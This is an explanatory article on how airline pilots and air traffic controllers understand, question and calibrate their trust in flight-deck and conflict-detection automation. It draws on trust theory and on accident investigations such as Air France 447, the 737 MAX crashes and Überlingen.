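# How pilots and air traffic controllers understand and decide to trust automated systems

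## How aircraft and traffic systems communicate with pilots and controllers

Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, usually around takeoff and landing, and supervise automatic systems for the rest. Air traffic controllers watch a computer-generated display of traffic on which software marks likely conflicts. Both groups have to understand what the software is doing and decide how much to rely on it. It communicates through mode names, symbols, tones and short spoken commands, and very little of it can answer questions. A pilot who wonders why the aircraft has started to descend has to work it out from other displays or training, or ask the other pilot.

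### The flight deck

Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces. The autothrottle (called autothrust by Airbus) sets engine power. The flight management system (FMS) is a computer that stores the planned route with its altitude and speed limits and calculates a path to fly. The flight director draws steering bars on the pilot's main display so that the pilot can follow the same guidance by hand.

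Pilots give these systems immediate instructions, such as a new heading or altitude, through the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons below the windscreen. They enter longer-term instructions, such as a change of route, on the FMS keyboard. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for crews, calls the first kind "selected" guidance and the second "managed".

A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls and which target it aims for. For example, the mode determines whether the autopilot or the autothrust controls airspeed, even when the target speed stays the same. In a climb, thrust normally stays fixed and the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. In cruise or on approach, the autopilot uses the nose to hold the altitude or the glide path, and the autothrust holds the airspeed by adjusting engine thrust.

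The flight mode annunciator shows which modes are active and which are armed, meaning they will take over when a condition is met. It is a strip that usually runs across the top of the main display, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024). The Airbus version has five columns, with active modes in green and armed modes in cyan, and a white box surrounds any new label for ten seconds, according to FlyByWire's *Flight Mode Annunciator*, which describes a simulated aircraft. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* also lists green for active modes but white for armed ones, so a pilot who changes aircraft can misread a color.

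Warnings use separate channels. US rules have required the ground proximity warning system on airliners since 1974. It combined a radar altimeter with a trend calculator and produced seven visual and spoken messages. Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, report that pilots did not fully trust the early version because it sensed only the terrain directly below and missed a mountain ahead. A 1990s redesign addressed this problem. The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) goes beyond warning by issuing a resolution advisory, which commands the crew to change or limit the climb or descent rate to avoid another aircraft.

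### The controller's position

A controller's display shows each aircraft as a symbol with a label giving details such as its altitude. Older displays mixed raw radar returns with computer-generated symbols. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air navigation organization, notes in its guidelines on conflict alerts that entirely computer-generated displays have since become the norm. The system behind the display also holds flight data for each aircraft: the filed plan, the route and the altitude to which the controller has cleared it.

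Controllers must keep aircraft apart by at least a set minimum, and a conflict is a predicted breach of that minimum. They find conflicts by scanning for aircraft at the same level, discarding pairs that clearly will not meet, and measuring the rest. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives an example. The first aircraft is 100 nautical miles from a crossing point and flying at 400 knots, so it arrives in 15 minutes. The second is 120 miles from the point but flies 60 knots faster, so it makes up 15 of the 20 extra miles in that time and is five miles from the point when the first aircraft crosses. The distance between them then keeps shrinking, so they will pass closer than the five miles that controllers normally keep between aircraft en route.

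Software now does much of this arithmetic, over three time spans:

- **Short-term conflict alert** looks one or two minutes ahead, mainly from radar tracks, and warns that a breach is close.
- **Tactical controller tools** look five to eight minutes ahead. Some versions also propose a clearance, such as a ten-degree right turn for one aircraft, as SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* describes.
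- **Medium-term conflict detection** looks about 20 minutes ahead, using flight plans and the clearances that controllers have entered.

EUROCONTROL classes the short-term alert, unlike the other two, as a safety net, and managers must ignore its presence when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. The longer-range tools exist partly to let controllers handle more traffic, so they may change how controllers work. When the short-term alert goes off, the controller must assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. The planning controller has more discretion over a medium-term warning. According to SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025), they can ignore it, change the conditions under which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or pass the problem to the tactical controller, who talks to the aircraft.

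EUROCONTROL's guidelines distinguish false alerts, which match no real hazard (a radar reflection can cause one), from nuisance alerts, which follow the system's rules but which the controller judges unnecessary. Tuning the software to reduce nuisance alerts also reduces warning time, and EUROCONTROL accepts that some real conflicts will get too little warning. The guidelines also note that a controller may not see the reason for a correct alert, because whatever kept the conflict from being noticed earlier can still be present.

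### What the channels convey

The messages on both sides fall into four kinds.

| Kind of message | Flight deck | Controller's position | Left for the person to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Active modes, speed, altitude | Position, level, speed | Whether this is the state they wanted |
| Warning | Ground proximity warning | Short-term conflict alert | What set it off, and whether the danger is real |
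| Recommended action | Flight director bars, resolution advisory | Proposed turn | Whether it suits the situation, where they have a choice |
| Intention | Armed modes, FMS route | Predicted trajectory | Whether and when it will happen |

Intention is the least certain of these. An armed mode takes over only if its condition is met. A predicted trajectory depends on its data, so it becomes outdated if a flight weaves around storms and the controller does not enter each change. Conventional medium-term tools also usually calculate one path per aircraft and leave out the uncertainty in how it will fly. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, by Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy, aims to correct this weakness.

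### One command, from the knob to the annunciator

Suppose a controller clears an Airbus to climb from 12,000 to 16,000 feet. The pilot flying turns the altitude knob until the window reads 16,000, then pulls it to start the climb. Two labels on the annunciator turn green: THR CLB, meaning the engines are at climb thrust, and OP CLB, for "open climb", in which the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. ALT appears in cyan because the mode that will level the aircraft off is armed. The figure 16,000 also appears beside the altitude scale.

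Airbus wants the pilot to check and announce the labels and the target after every such action, so that the other pilot can check them too. Near 16,000 feet, the armed mode becomes active and the autopilot begins to level off. The THR CLB label changes to SPEED because engine thrust now controls the speed. This usually works, but pilots report some level-offs that fail.

Suppose that halfway up the nose drops and the climb slows. The green labels have not changed, and nothing on the strip explains why. A pilot with a good mental model (an understanding of how the system behaves and why) can reason that thrust is fixed, so the autopilot must be lowering the nose to gain speed, perhaps because the wind shifted or somebody selected a higher speed. Without that model, the pilot sees an aircraft that has more or less stopped following its instructions. Even when a label does change, it may not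 show the cause. V/S, for vertical speed, may appear because a pilot selected it or because the automation dropped out of another mode by itself, and the label is the same in both cases.

The Airbus note lists questions that a pilot should be able to answer. Most concern the present and the near future, such as which mode is engaged, which is armed, and whether the aircraft is following the intended path. The displays, which are meant to confirm that the systems have accepted a selection, help pilots answer these. Another question is why the designers built the system as they did, which pilots have to learn from manuals and training.

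Aircraft already transmit the altitude selected on board, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, describes a conflict alert that uses it. If a pilot cleared to 16,000 feet mishears and sets 18,000, the software can check the selected level for conflicts before the aircraft starts to climb. The controller gets a warning based on what the pilot intends to do, without a radio call, but still has to find out which of them made the mistake.

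### Questioning a system that cannot converse

People who doubt an automated system have several ways to interrogate it, and the time available largely decides which they use.

Pilots can check the flight management system (FMS) against other instruments. Airbus' *Operations Golden Rules* (2022), whose text dates from January 2004, describes how to check the FMS's estimate of the aircraft's position when satellite positioning is not available. The crew enters a radio beacon into the FMS and compares the distance the FMS calculates with the distance the beacon receiver measures directly. If the two differ by more than the procedure allows, the crew stops navigating by the FMS and steers by selected headings and the beacons.

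Pilots can inspect the inputs. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US regulator, the FAA, asks airlines to teach "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare a figure with a rule of thumb before they use it. If someone types in the wrong weight at the gate, the system can calculate correctly and still give a takeoff speed that is badly wrong. These checks catch gross errors but miss small ones, because the answer still looks plausible.

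Controllers with the right equipment can test a clearance before issuing it. SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* describes a function that builds a temporary trajectory from the proposed clearance and runs it through the medium-term conflict detection software. The display then shows the real and hypothetical traffic together. Of the systems described here, this comes closest to letting a controller ask a question and get an answer. However, the calculation may take a few seconds, which is long for someone switching quickly between tasks, and its result is too uncertain for cases in which a mile or two decides whether the aircraft stay safely apart.

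The FAA describes a routine in which a pilot confirms an FMS entry with the other pilot, activates it, monitors the result and intervenes if it goes wrong. Some airlines had crews call out every mode change, but found that crews tended to stop doing so as workload rose, which is when they are more likely to miss a change. Some operators now reserve callouts for unexpected changes and critical phases of flight.

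As a last resort, pilots can disconnect the automation. If the aircraft leaves its intended path and there is no time to analyze why, Airbus tells crews to step down from FMS guidance to selected guidance, or from selected guidance to hand flying, before trying to fix the problem by reprogramming. In an FAA example, a pilot changes the FMS route and expects a level right turn, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and restores the path by hand. This is an automation surprise, in which automation does something its user did not expect, and the pilot deals with it without learning the cause. Controllers have no real equivalent. Local rules may let them suppress conflict alerts for certain flights or areas, but they must still separate the traffic.

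### Trust, and what people do with it

*Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goal in an uncertain situation. It is distinct from reliance and compliance, which are behaviors, so an observer cannot infer trust from behavior alone. *Reliance* means leaving a task to a system, or taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. *Compliance* means doing what an alert or advisory calls for. A pilot can comply with a resolution advisory while doubting it, because procedure requires it, and a tired controller can rely on a tool without having any particular opinion of it.

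Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. The SKYbrary article on tactical tools inadvertently shows why the situation matters. It states that when the tool shows no warnings, the controller can be assured that no potential conflicts exist. It later cautions that versions based only on radar data are unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. A controller who took the first statement at face value would rely on the absence of warnings when it is least informative. EUROCONTROL's training requirements state that controllers should learn where the short-term alert works well and, more importantly, where it does not, the main example being sudden maneuvers.

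EUROCONTROL names reliability and transparency among the sources of trust. *Transparency* is how far a system shows its inputs, reasoning, plans and limits. *Explainability* is its ability to give users understandable reasons for its outputs. The annunciator is transparent about which modes are active and armed, but it doesn't explain why they are. A system could also offer a neat reason for an output without showing the data behind it.

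What a person needs from a system depends on whether it informs, advises or acts. Regulators divide these roles further in their levels for AI. A system that *informs* leaves the person to interpret the information and decide how to respond. A system that *advises* proposes an action, which the person may accept or reject unless it is a resolution advisory, which they are required to follow. A system that *acts* carries out the action itself, and the person has to notice any fault and step in. The same guidance can be used for both advising and acting. Flight director bars show it as advice to a pilot who is flying by hand, and the autopilot, once engaged, follows it directly.

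All of this can happen within seconds. In another FAA example, a pilot sees the aircraft sink slightly below the glide path and lose speed. Wind-shear warnings sound, and the flight guidance automatically switches to commands for an escape maneuver. The pilot decides not to interfere.

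## Theories of when people trust and rely on automation

The pilot who left the wind-shear escape to the flight guidance had no time to check its calculations, so the decision depended on an attitude formed earlier. Psychologists and engineers have spent about four decades studying how people form such attitudes and when they act on them. Their theories define good reliance and predict where people will fall short of it, but they can't establish how often pilots and controllers actually do.

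### What trust rests on

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. On their account, trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation is one that procedures don't cover. It rests on three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it.
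- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why the designers built it.

A pilot may trust the autopilot to level off at a selected altitude because it has done so on several hundred flights, because they understand how the armed mode captures the altitude, or because they know that designers intended it for this job. Trust that rests on only one of these reasons tends to be fragile. If a level-off fails, a pilot who knows only the good record has no other reason to trust the autopilot. A pilot who also understands how the capture works may recognize that a late change to the selected altitude caused the failure, and keep trusting the mode in ordinary climbs.

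Purpose is the hardest of the three to apply to machines. Between people it means something like loyalty or goodwill, which an autopilot cannot have. Lee and See treat it as the designers' intention, which helps only if someone has explained it to the user. Purpose can also be the first basis for trust. Muir and Moray found that trust moved from faith toward predictability among operators who had read a description of the automation beforehand. An early theory had proposed the opposite order, which trust in a person often follows. Newly trained pilots are in a similar position to those operators, since they learn what a mode is for before they have seen it work many times.

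Trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add that trust should change by enough when capability changes (resolution) and should attach to the right function at the right moment (specificity). For example, a conflict tool that uses only radar data is less reliable for climbing aircraft. If a controller trusts it moderately for all traffic, that trust may match the tool's average reliability but be too high for climbing aircraft and too low for the others.

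Trust also changes with experience. In laboratory simulations of industrial plants, a fault affected trust most at first, and the effect then faded gradually. An equation with this pattern of effects accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automatic controls. Small faults with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. People would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance.

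How much people rely on automation depends on their trust in it, but also on their confidence in their own skill, the risk, their workload and the effort of setting the system up. In a study of car navigation, errors reduced drivers' reliance more in a city they knew well. Including so many factors makes the theory realistic but rather hard to refute, because one or another can explain almost any decision afterwards. It predicts more firmly that people who learn where a system works well and where it does not will rely on it more selectively. Lee and See cite an experiment in which such training improved trust in controllers' decision aids. If such training changed what people said about a tool but never when they used it, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

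### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the standard terms for how people use automation and how that use goes wrong. *Use* is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, such as failing to monitor an autopilot. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it. An airline that made crews use a poorly designed mode would be abusing automation in this sense, and could lead its pilots to misuse or disuse automation.

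These names describe outcomes, so to apply them fairly an investigator needs a standard for how much reliance would have been right. A missed failure does not by itself prove misuse. Checking an instrument takes attention away from other things, so a pilot who only occasionally checks a very reliable display may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss a failure one day. Lee and See report this argument from Moray, along with experiments that suggest overtrust. In those experiments, people with several tasks were poor at detecting failures in a highly reliable system, while people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all of them. The poor detection by people with several tasks also appeared in repeat studies with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. These results are consistent with both overtrust and a reasonable division of attention, and detection rates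 alone can't distinguish the two.

Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which often arise because designers choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is.

### Acting on an alert and relying on silence

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that conflict-detection software checks 100,000 pairs of aircraft, and that 1 in every 1,000 pairs is in conflict. The software gives an alert for 99% of the conflicts and a false alert for 1% of the safe pairs.

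| Invented example | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No conflict | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are true, or about 9%. The software catches nearly every conflict, but safe pairs are so much more common that false alerts from just 1% of them far outnumber the true alerts. Catching every conflict would raise the share of true alerts to only 9.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 17%. In airspace where 1 check in 100 involved a conflict, half of the same software's alerts would be true.

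Only 1 of the 98,902 silent checks misses a conflict, so the controller has excellent grounds for relying on silence, but poor grounds for believing any particular alert. Because no single level of trust suits both, it is useful to separate compliance (responding to alerts) from reliance (assuming there is no conflict when the system is silent), as Meyer does in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

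Whether to act on a 9% chance depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true, *F* the cost of a needless response and *M* the cost of ignoring a true alert. Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, if a response that prevents a real conflict counts as free. Responding is therefore cheaper when

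*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

In the example there are 999 false alerts and 99 true ones, so following the alert is worthwhile if ignoring a true one is more than about ten times as bad as making a needless maneuver. An unnecessary turn uses some fuel and requires a radio call. The case for turning would be overwhelming if a true alert meant a certain collision, but it is much weaker if the aircraft would only have passed at four miles instead of five.

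The rule omits some factors. A needless maneuver may create a conflict with a third aircraft, which raises *F*, and controllers can look at the traffic before they act. People also do not necessarily follow the rule. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the experiment that first suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance, found that participants did not make the best use of either valid or invalid warnings.

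The same arithmetic applies to real conflict software. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analyzed the FAA's medium-term conflict probe using recorded traffic from the Washington center, shifted in time to create conflicts. With its existing settings, the probe caught about 92% of conflicts and gave false alerts for about 8% of the other encounters, yet only about 1 alert in 10 was valid. Better settings raised this to about 1 in 5.

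The same analysis shows that a single reliability figure can mean little, because it depends on which cases are counted. The probe was about 92% correct if Rein and colleagues counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other, but about 10% correct if they gave no credit for harmless pairs that the software had rightly ignored. They also pooled 12 experiments and estimated that automation must be 65% correct before it helps. This estimate is too weak a basis for a design threshold, because its plausible range runs from 39% to 72% and only one of the 12 experiments involved air traffic control.

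### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Meyer's distinction and Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse both imply that frequent false alarms will reduce compliance, because people stop believing the alarms. Misses should instead reduce reliance, since people who can't assume that no alarm means no problem have to keep checking for themselves.

The best-known test on working controllers contradicted the prediction about false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false, at five US facilities. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses to true alerts or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

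That result rules out a simple version of the theory, in which every extra false alarm reduces compliance. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people weigh the odds. When 53% of alerts are true, someone weighing the odds should respond even if ignoring a true alert is slightly less harmful than responding needlessly. Also, controllers who have already seen the conflict do not really depend on the alert.

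In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from 11 months in one West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. At that rate, following every alert would be worthwhile only if ignoring a true alert did more than about 150 times as much harm as responding needlessly. If false alarms lead controllers to ignore a system, they should do so here, but two true alerts are far too few to show whether they did.

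Experiments can vary the kind of error an aid makes. Rein and colleagues include one in which students flew a simulated aircraft with aids that were each 60% correct. One aid caught every event but gave false alarms in 80% of the safe cases. It made performance worse than having no aid on both measures, by more than two standard deviations. The other gave no false alarms but caught only 20% of events, and its effects were mixed and not statistically significant. In another experiment, on the control of drones, false alarms and misses did roughly equal harm. The kind of error can therefore matter even when the percentage correct is the same. But these scores measure overall performance, so they can't confirm that compliance and reliance respond separately. Evidence that false alarms also made people distrust an aid's silence would count against a clean separation.

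### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator with perfectly calibrated trust in automation could still be unable to take over from it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then does only the difficult parts of the job, with less practice to prepare for them.

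She writes mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks, and describes three things operators lose when they no longer control the process by hand. Their physical control skills fade, especially timing and the sense of how large a correction to make. Their knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using it. Finally, they lose the picture that manual operators build up of the plant's current state and where it is heading. Some manual operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to form this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over must act without it. Since something has usually gone wrong by then, the operator needs more skill than normal control requires.

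Monitoring does not solve this, because even motivated people can't keep their attention on a source of information where little happens for more than about half an hour, according to research Bainbridge cites. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. For example, an autopilot that holds the wings level against a growing imbalance may leave the pilot little to notice until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A plant operator may be able to shut the process down after a failure, but a flight crew has to keep the aircraft flying while they find out what happened.

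Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. The theory predicts that crews who seldom fly by hand will take over less well than crews who do so often, especially in unfamiliar failures. Her argument would be much weaker if measurements of pilots' skills showed no such gap. The monitoring experiments in Lee and See's review complicate it, because people who only monitored did well and people who also had other work did badly. Competing tasks may therefore matter more than boredom. Ten minutes of manual control during a simulated flight substantially improved people's later detection of automation failures, which supports her remedy.

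*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. In all three, variation in human performance is usually treated as a liability to control, but most training, procedures and designs work only if people adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge had already noted that organizations train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their judgment when something happens that the procedures don't cover.

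### Levels of automation

How much a person has to trust automation depends partly on how much of the job it does. Engineers often describe this as a level on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated the level of automation from the four kinds of work it can do, which are acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The short-term conflict alert does the first two and leaves the rest to the controller. TCAS also chooses the action, which the crew normally carries out. An autopilot holding a heading carries out an action that the pilot chose.

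Lee and See use this model to predict that, after a fault, trust recovers more slowly in automation that acts, such as an autopilot, than in automation that gives alerts. Controllers can compare an alert with the traffic on their display whether or not they rely on it, but pilots can observe an autopilot's performance only while it is flying. People who have switched to manual control therefore don't see that the automation is working again. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover in one plant simulation after reliability improved.

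Kaliardos (2022), who works at the FAA, argues in *Enough Fluff* against using levels of automation in aviation, especially single scales, because an aircraft has potentially hundreds of functions, automated in different ways. A pilot who steers by hand, follows the flight director bars and leaves the speed to the autothrottle is using automation for some functions and not for others, so one number describes the situation badly. FAA specialists who approve a design examine each function in detail, along with its links to the others and the role it gives the pilot. They don't use levels, because levels hide the details they need. Many airlines that based policies on levels of automation had to revise those policies to match what pilots did.

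The standard for automated driving in cars has six levels, while Kaliardos counts 24 combinations of function and circumstance even in a coarse breakdown of the driving task. Level 1 covers help with either steering or speed and Level 2 covers both, so the standard ranks systems that differ in kind. An FAA scheme for future air taxis has only three categories, and today's airliners seem to fit at least two of them.

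Kaliardos accepts that categories can help organize research, and considers two dimensions a reasonable minimum for any classification. The objection to levels is strongest when regulators attach requirements to them, as a US advisory committee on drones appeared to recommend for pilot qualifications in 2022. Such requirements are sound only if systems at the same level make similar demands on people. Two autopilots that do the same work but announce mode changes differently could easily make different demands on pilots.

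### Is more trust better?

Some work on automation assumes that trust should be increased. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), written for designers of air traffic tools, has the stated aim of "facilitating and fostering human trust". A reasonable argument for this is that controllers who distrust a good tool do not use it, so they never see the evidence that would change their minds. A poor first impression can last even after the tool has improved.

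Mistaken distrust should be corrected, but Lee and See's advice is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and several of the experiments they review support it. In one, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, which don't necessarily make the advice better. In another, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft positions was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data.

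People who tend to trust automation do not necessarily trust it blindly. In one study, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. A questionnaire about general attitudes is therefore a poor guide to who will miss a failure. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but say this needs more research. An increase in controllers' reported trust after a redesign is an improvement only if they had previously underrated the tool, and checking this requires data on how well the tool performs in different kinds of traffic.

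Designers may even be justified in giving up some capability to improve calibration. The best-performing algorithm can be very hard to understand, and Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable one might sometimes produce better results because people could tell when to use it. Bainbridge had earlier argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient.

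## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators can often establish to the second what an automated system did and displayed, because recorders store modes, alerts and the pilots' conversation. Official reports are weaker evidence of what the crew understood, which investigators have to infer, often after accidents that none of the crew survived.

A message from a system to its user can fail in four ways:

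- **Missing.** The system does something, or stops doing it, without any message.
- **Ambiguous.** The message fits more than one situation.
- **Misleading.** The message points to the wrong conclusion, for example because a sensor is faulty.
- **Correct but not understood.** The message is accurate, but the person does not notice it, know what it implies or believe it.

Training can help pilots understand a correct label, but it can't add an alert that the designers left out.

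### Modes that pilots misunderstood

On the night of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach required a descent angle of about 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute at normal approach speed. The aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet a minute, according to the French Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993).

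One control on the A320 sets either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The digits 33 mean 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet a minute in the other. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* states as fact that the crew confused the two. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) says that the cause could not be established with certainty, but calls a confusion of modes or a wrongly set figure "quite probable" and a fault in the control panel "very improbable". The aircraft was almost certainly in the mode that controls the rate.

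If the crew did confuse the modes, they misread a figure that was ambiguous unless they also checked the mode label. They probably believed that the autopilot was following the correct slope. The unusually low nose and increasing speed contradicted this, but radar guidance had left the aircraft to one side of the approach path, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it. They also omitted many of the required callouts and height checks. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the copilot 61, and the Commission of Investigation noted that neither had flown an aircraft of its generation before training on it. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system to give a final warning.

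The Commission of Investigation recommended showing descent targets in unambiguous units. It also wanted the target to appear on the pilot's main display, where pilots are taught to check the result of a command.

The pilot of Asiana 214 misunderstood what a correct mode label implied. The Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, and three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2014 that the aircraft was too high on the approach and the pilot selected a mode called flight level change. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation added power and began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to HOLD, where it leaves the levers in place and does not control speed.

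The annunciator showed HOLD, but the pilot believed that the autothrottle would add power if the aircraft became too slow, as it does in other modes. The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103, and the crew tried to abandon the landing too late. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and poor monitoring of airspeed. It listed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

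HOLD accurately describes what happens to the levers, but a pilot must already know that it also means nothing is controlling the speed. In Lee and See's terms, the pilot's trust lacked specificity, because he trusted the autothrottle in one mode based on its reliability in others.

### Faulty sensors

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls lost the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The crew saw messages about several of these consequences, but according to the final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), no message identified the underlying problem of unreliable airspeed readings.

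The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The stall warning correctly sounded for 54 continuous seconds as the aircraft stalled, and neither pilot mentioned it. It became misleading when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The system then treated its readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could raise the measured speed enough to bring the warning back. A pilot who judged by the sound alone could conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall. The flight director bars also disappeared and reappeared, and at times they directed the pilots to raise the nose.

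The BEA could not establish why the crew did not respond to the first long warning. They may not have taken it in under stress, may have thought it was false, or may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The remedy depends on the reason, because a more noticeable sound might help a pilot who did not hear the warning but would do little for one who did not believe it.

The pilots' manual for the Boeing 737 MAX left out the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a single sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On October 29, 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

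The false reading also set off the captain's stick shaker, a misleadingTactile warning of a stall that vibrates the control column. Other messages correctly showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but they gave little indication of why the nose kept dropping. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but it did not work on aircraft without an optional display. The captain repeatedly corrected the nose-down movement, probably without knowing the cause, and then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less.

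The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's dependence on one sensor, the lack of information for pilots, the miscalibrated sensor and the crew's difficulty managing the situation. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted movement of the tail and switch off the motor that drives it. The NTSB separately found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included the other alerts a faulty sensor would set off.

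Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond to the fault before Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, but at high speed they could not turn the manual control wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Better information about the fault was therefore not enough to prevent the crash. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributed the accident to MCAS acting on a false reading. The NTSB and the BEA, which had the same recordings, agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at high thrust.

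### Collision warnings

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller working at the Zurich center was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complied. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the climb command, but the captain continued to follow the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

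The TCAS command was correct, and the Tupolev's crew understood it, but the rules did not settle whether they should follow it or the controller. German investigators (2004) found that international and airline guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory. They named two immediate causes: the controller did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS command.

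The controller's display did not show TCAS commands, so he did not know that he was contradicting one. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to phone him, but could not get through.

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, collided near Washington as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS issued no command to maneuver before the collision. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's crew heard TCAS announce "Traffic, Traffic" about 19 seconds before impact, a traffic advisory that warns pilots to look for another aircraft. The announcement did not include the helicopter's direction or distance.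 PSA's manual required pilots to look for the traffic and not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone.

A resolution advisory did not follow because TCAS suppresses them near the ground, and the jet was only about 450 feet up.

| TCAS message | Suppressed in a descent | Suppressed in a climb |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory | Below 900 feet above the ground | Below 1,100 feet |
| Spoken traffic advisory | Below 400 feet | Below 600 feet |

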